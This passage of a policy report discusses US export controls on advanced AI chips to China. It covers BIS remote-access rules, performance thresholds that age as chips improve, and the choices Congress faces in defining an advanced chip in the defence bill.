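Quick rule changes burden companies that relied on the old rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that in 2014 BIS reaffirmed that renting out computing power was not an export. A company could have spent years building data centres for Chinese customers on that basis. It now has 90 days to get a licence if it is above the limit.

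The drafting of the rule has also drawn criticism. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. A rule written outside BIS can still be right, but BIS's engineers are best placed to spot problems such as the mixed data centre.

A threshold left unchanged also becomes stricter as chips improve. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the AI Diffusion Rule's annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP per recipient was already out of date. The TPP of some of its members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. The new data-centre limit will become outdated in the same way, since it allows 333 B200s but only 85 of the newer Rubin processors.

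BIS could raise such limits on a published schedule, as it plans to do with the transistor total for packages without HBM, so that companies know the limits in advance. Whether the limits should rise depends on what the control is for. If the aim is to keep Chinese AI developers a certain distance behind American ones, the limit can rise as American chips improve. But it may need to fall if the aim is to prevent Chinese developers from training models above a certain level of capability, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing power.

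### Definitions in the bills before Congress

Congress could write a definition into law, and BIS could not then change it alone. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the House's annual defence bill now includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

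The MATCH Act mainly concerns chipmaking equipment, while the other two depend on a definition of an advanced chip. The AI Overwatch Act, as Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, would let Congress review and block licences to sell advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.

The simplest way to define a chip in a statute is to refer to the BIS control list. Senator Cotton's original Chip Security Act did this by citing 3A090 and 4A090. The Act's scope would change whenever BIS changed those entries, which would keep the law up to date but also let BIS narrow it without a vote. A reference also carries over every uncertainty in 3A090, including how to classify a loose die.

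Congress could instead write performance thresholds into law. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate attached to its defence bill in 2025, declared that officials should refuse licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Congress dropped it from the final bill. Thresholds in law would stop an administration from relaxing the controls by itself, but the law would need to state clearly what to measure. At 4,800, the example package with four dies is over the threshold, while two packages with two dies each are under it.

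A third option is to name products. Faisal describes the current effort in Congress as a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Customers and officials would know at once which products a ban on "Blackwell" was aimed at, but the name covers gaming cards as well as data-centre processors. The ban would also stop working when Nvidia changed the name, whereas a performance limit would continue to apply. But a ban by name could cover both the two-die B200 and a version with one die, while a TPP limit of 21,000, like the one in the January 2026 licensing policy, would cover only the B200.

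Some opponents want Congress to leave the subject out of the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a bill that does not harm the American AI chip industry.

Putting too much technical detail in this bill could also make mistakes slow to fix. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on water projects and another on forests, and correcting a chip definition might have to wait for another large bill. BIS can act faster. It corrected parts of its December 2024 rule on HBM and chipmaking equipment about six weeks later, although the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the corrections had missed a drafting error in a software entry.

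Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring exporters to count all the dies in a package together, telling BIS to write a test for loose dies, and letting BIS set the thresholds by regulation. BIS could then adjust the thresholds as chips improve, but neither BIS nor an exporter could treat a four-die processor as four separate products.
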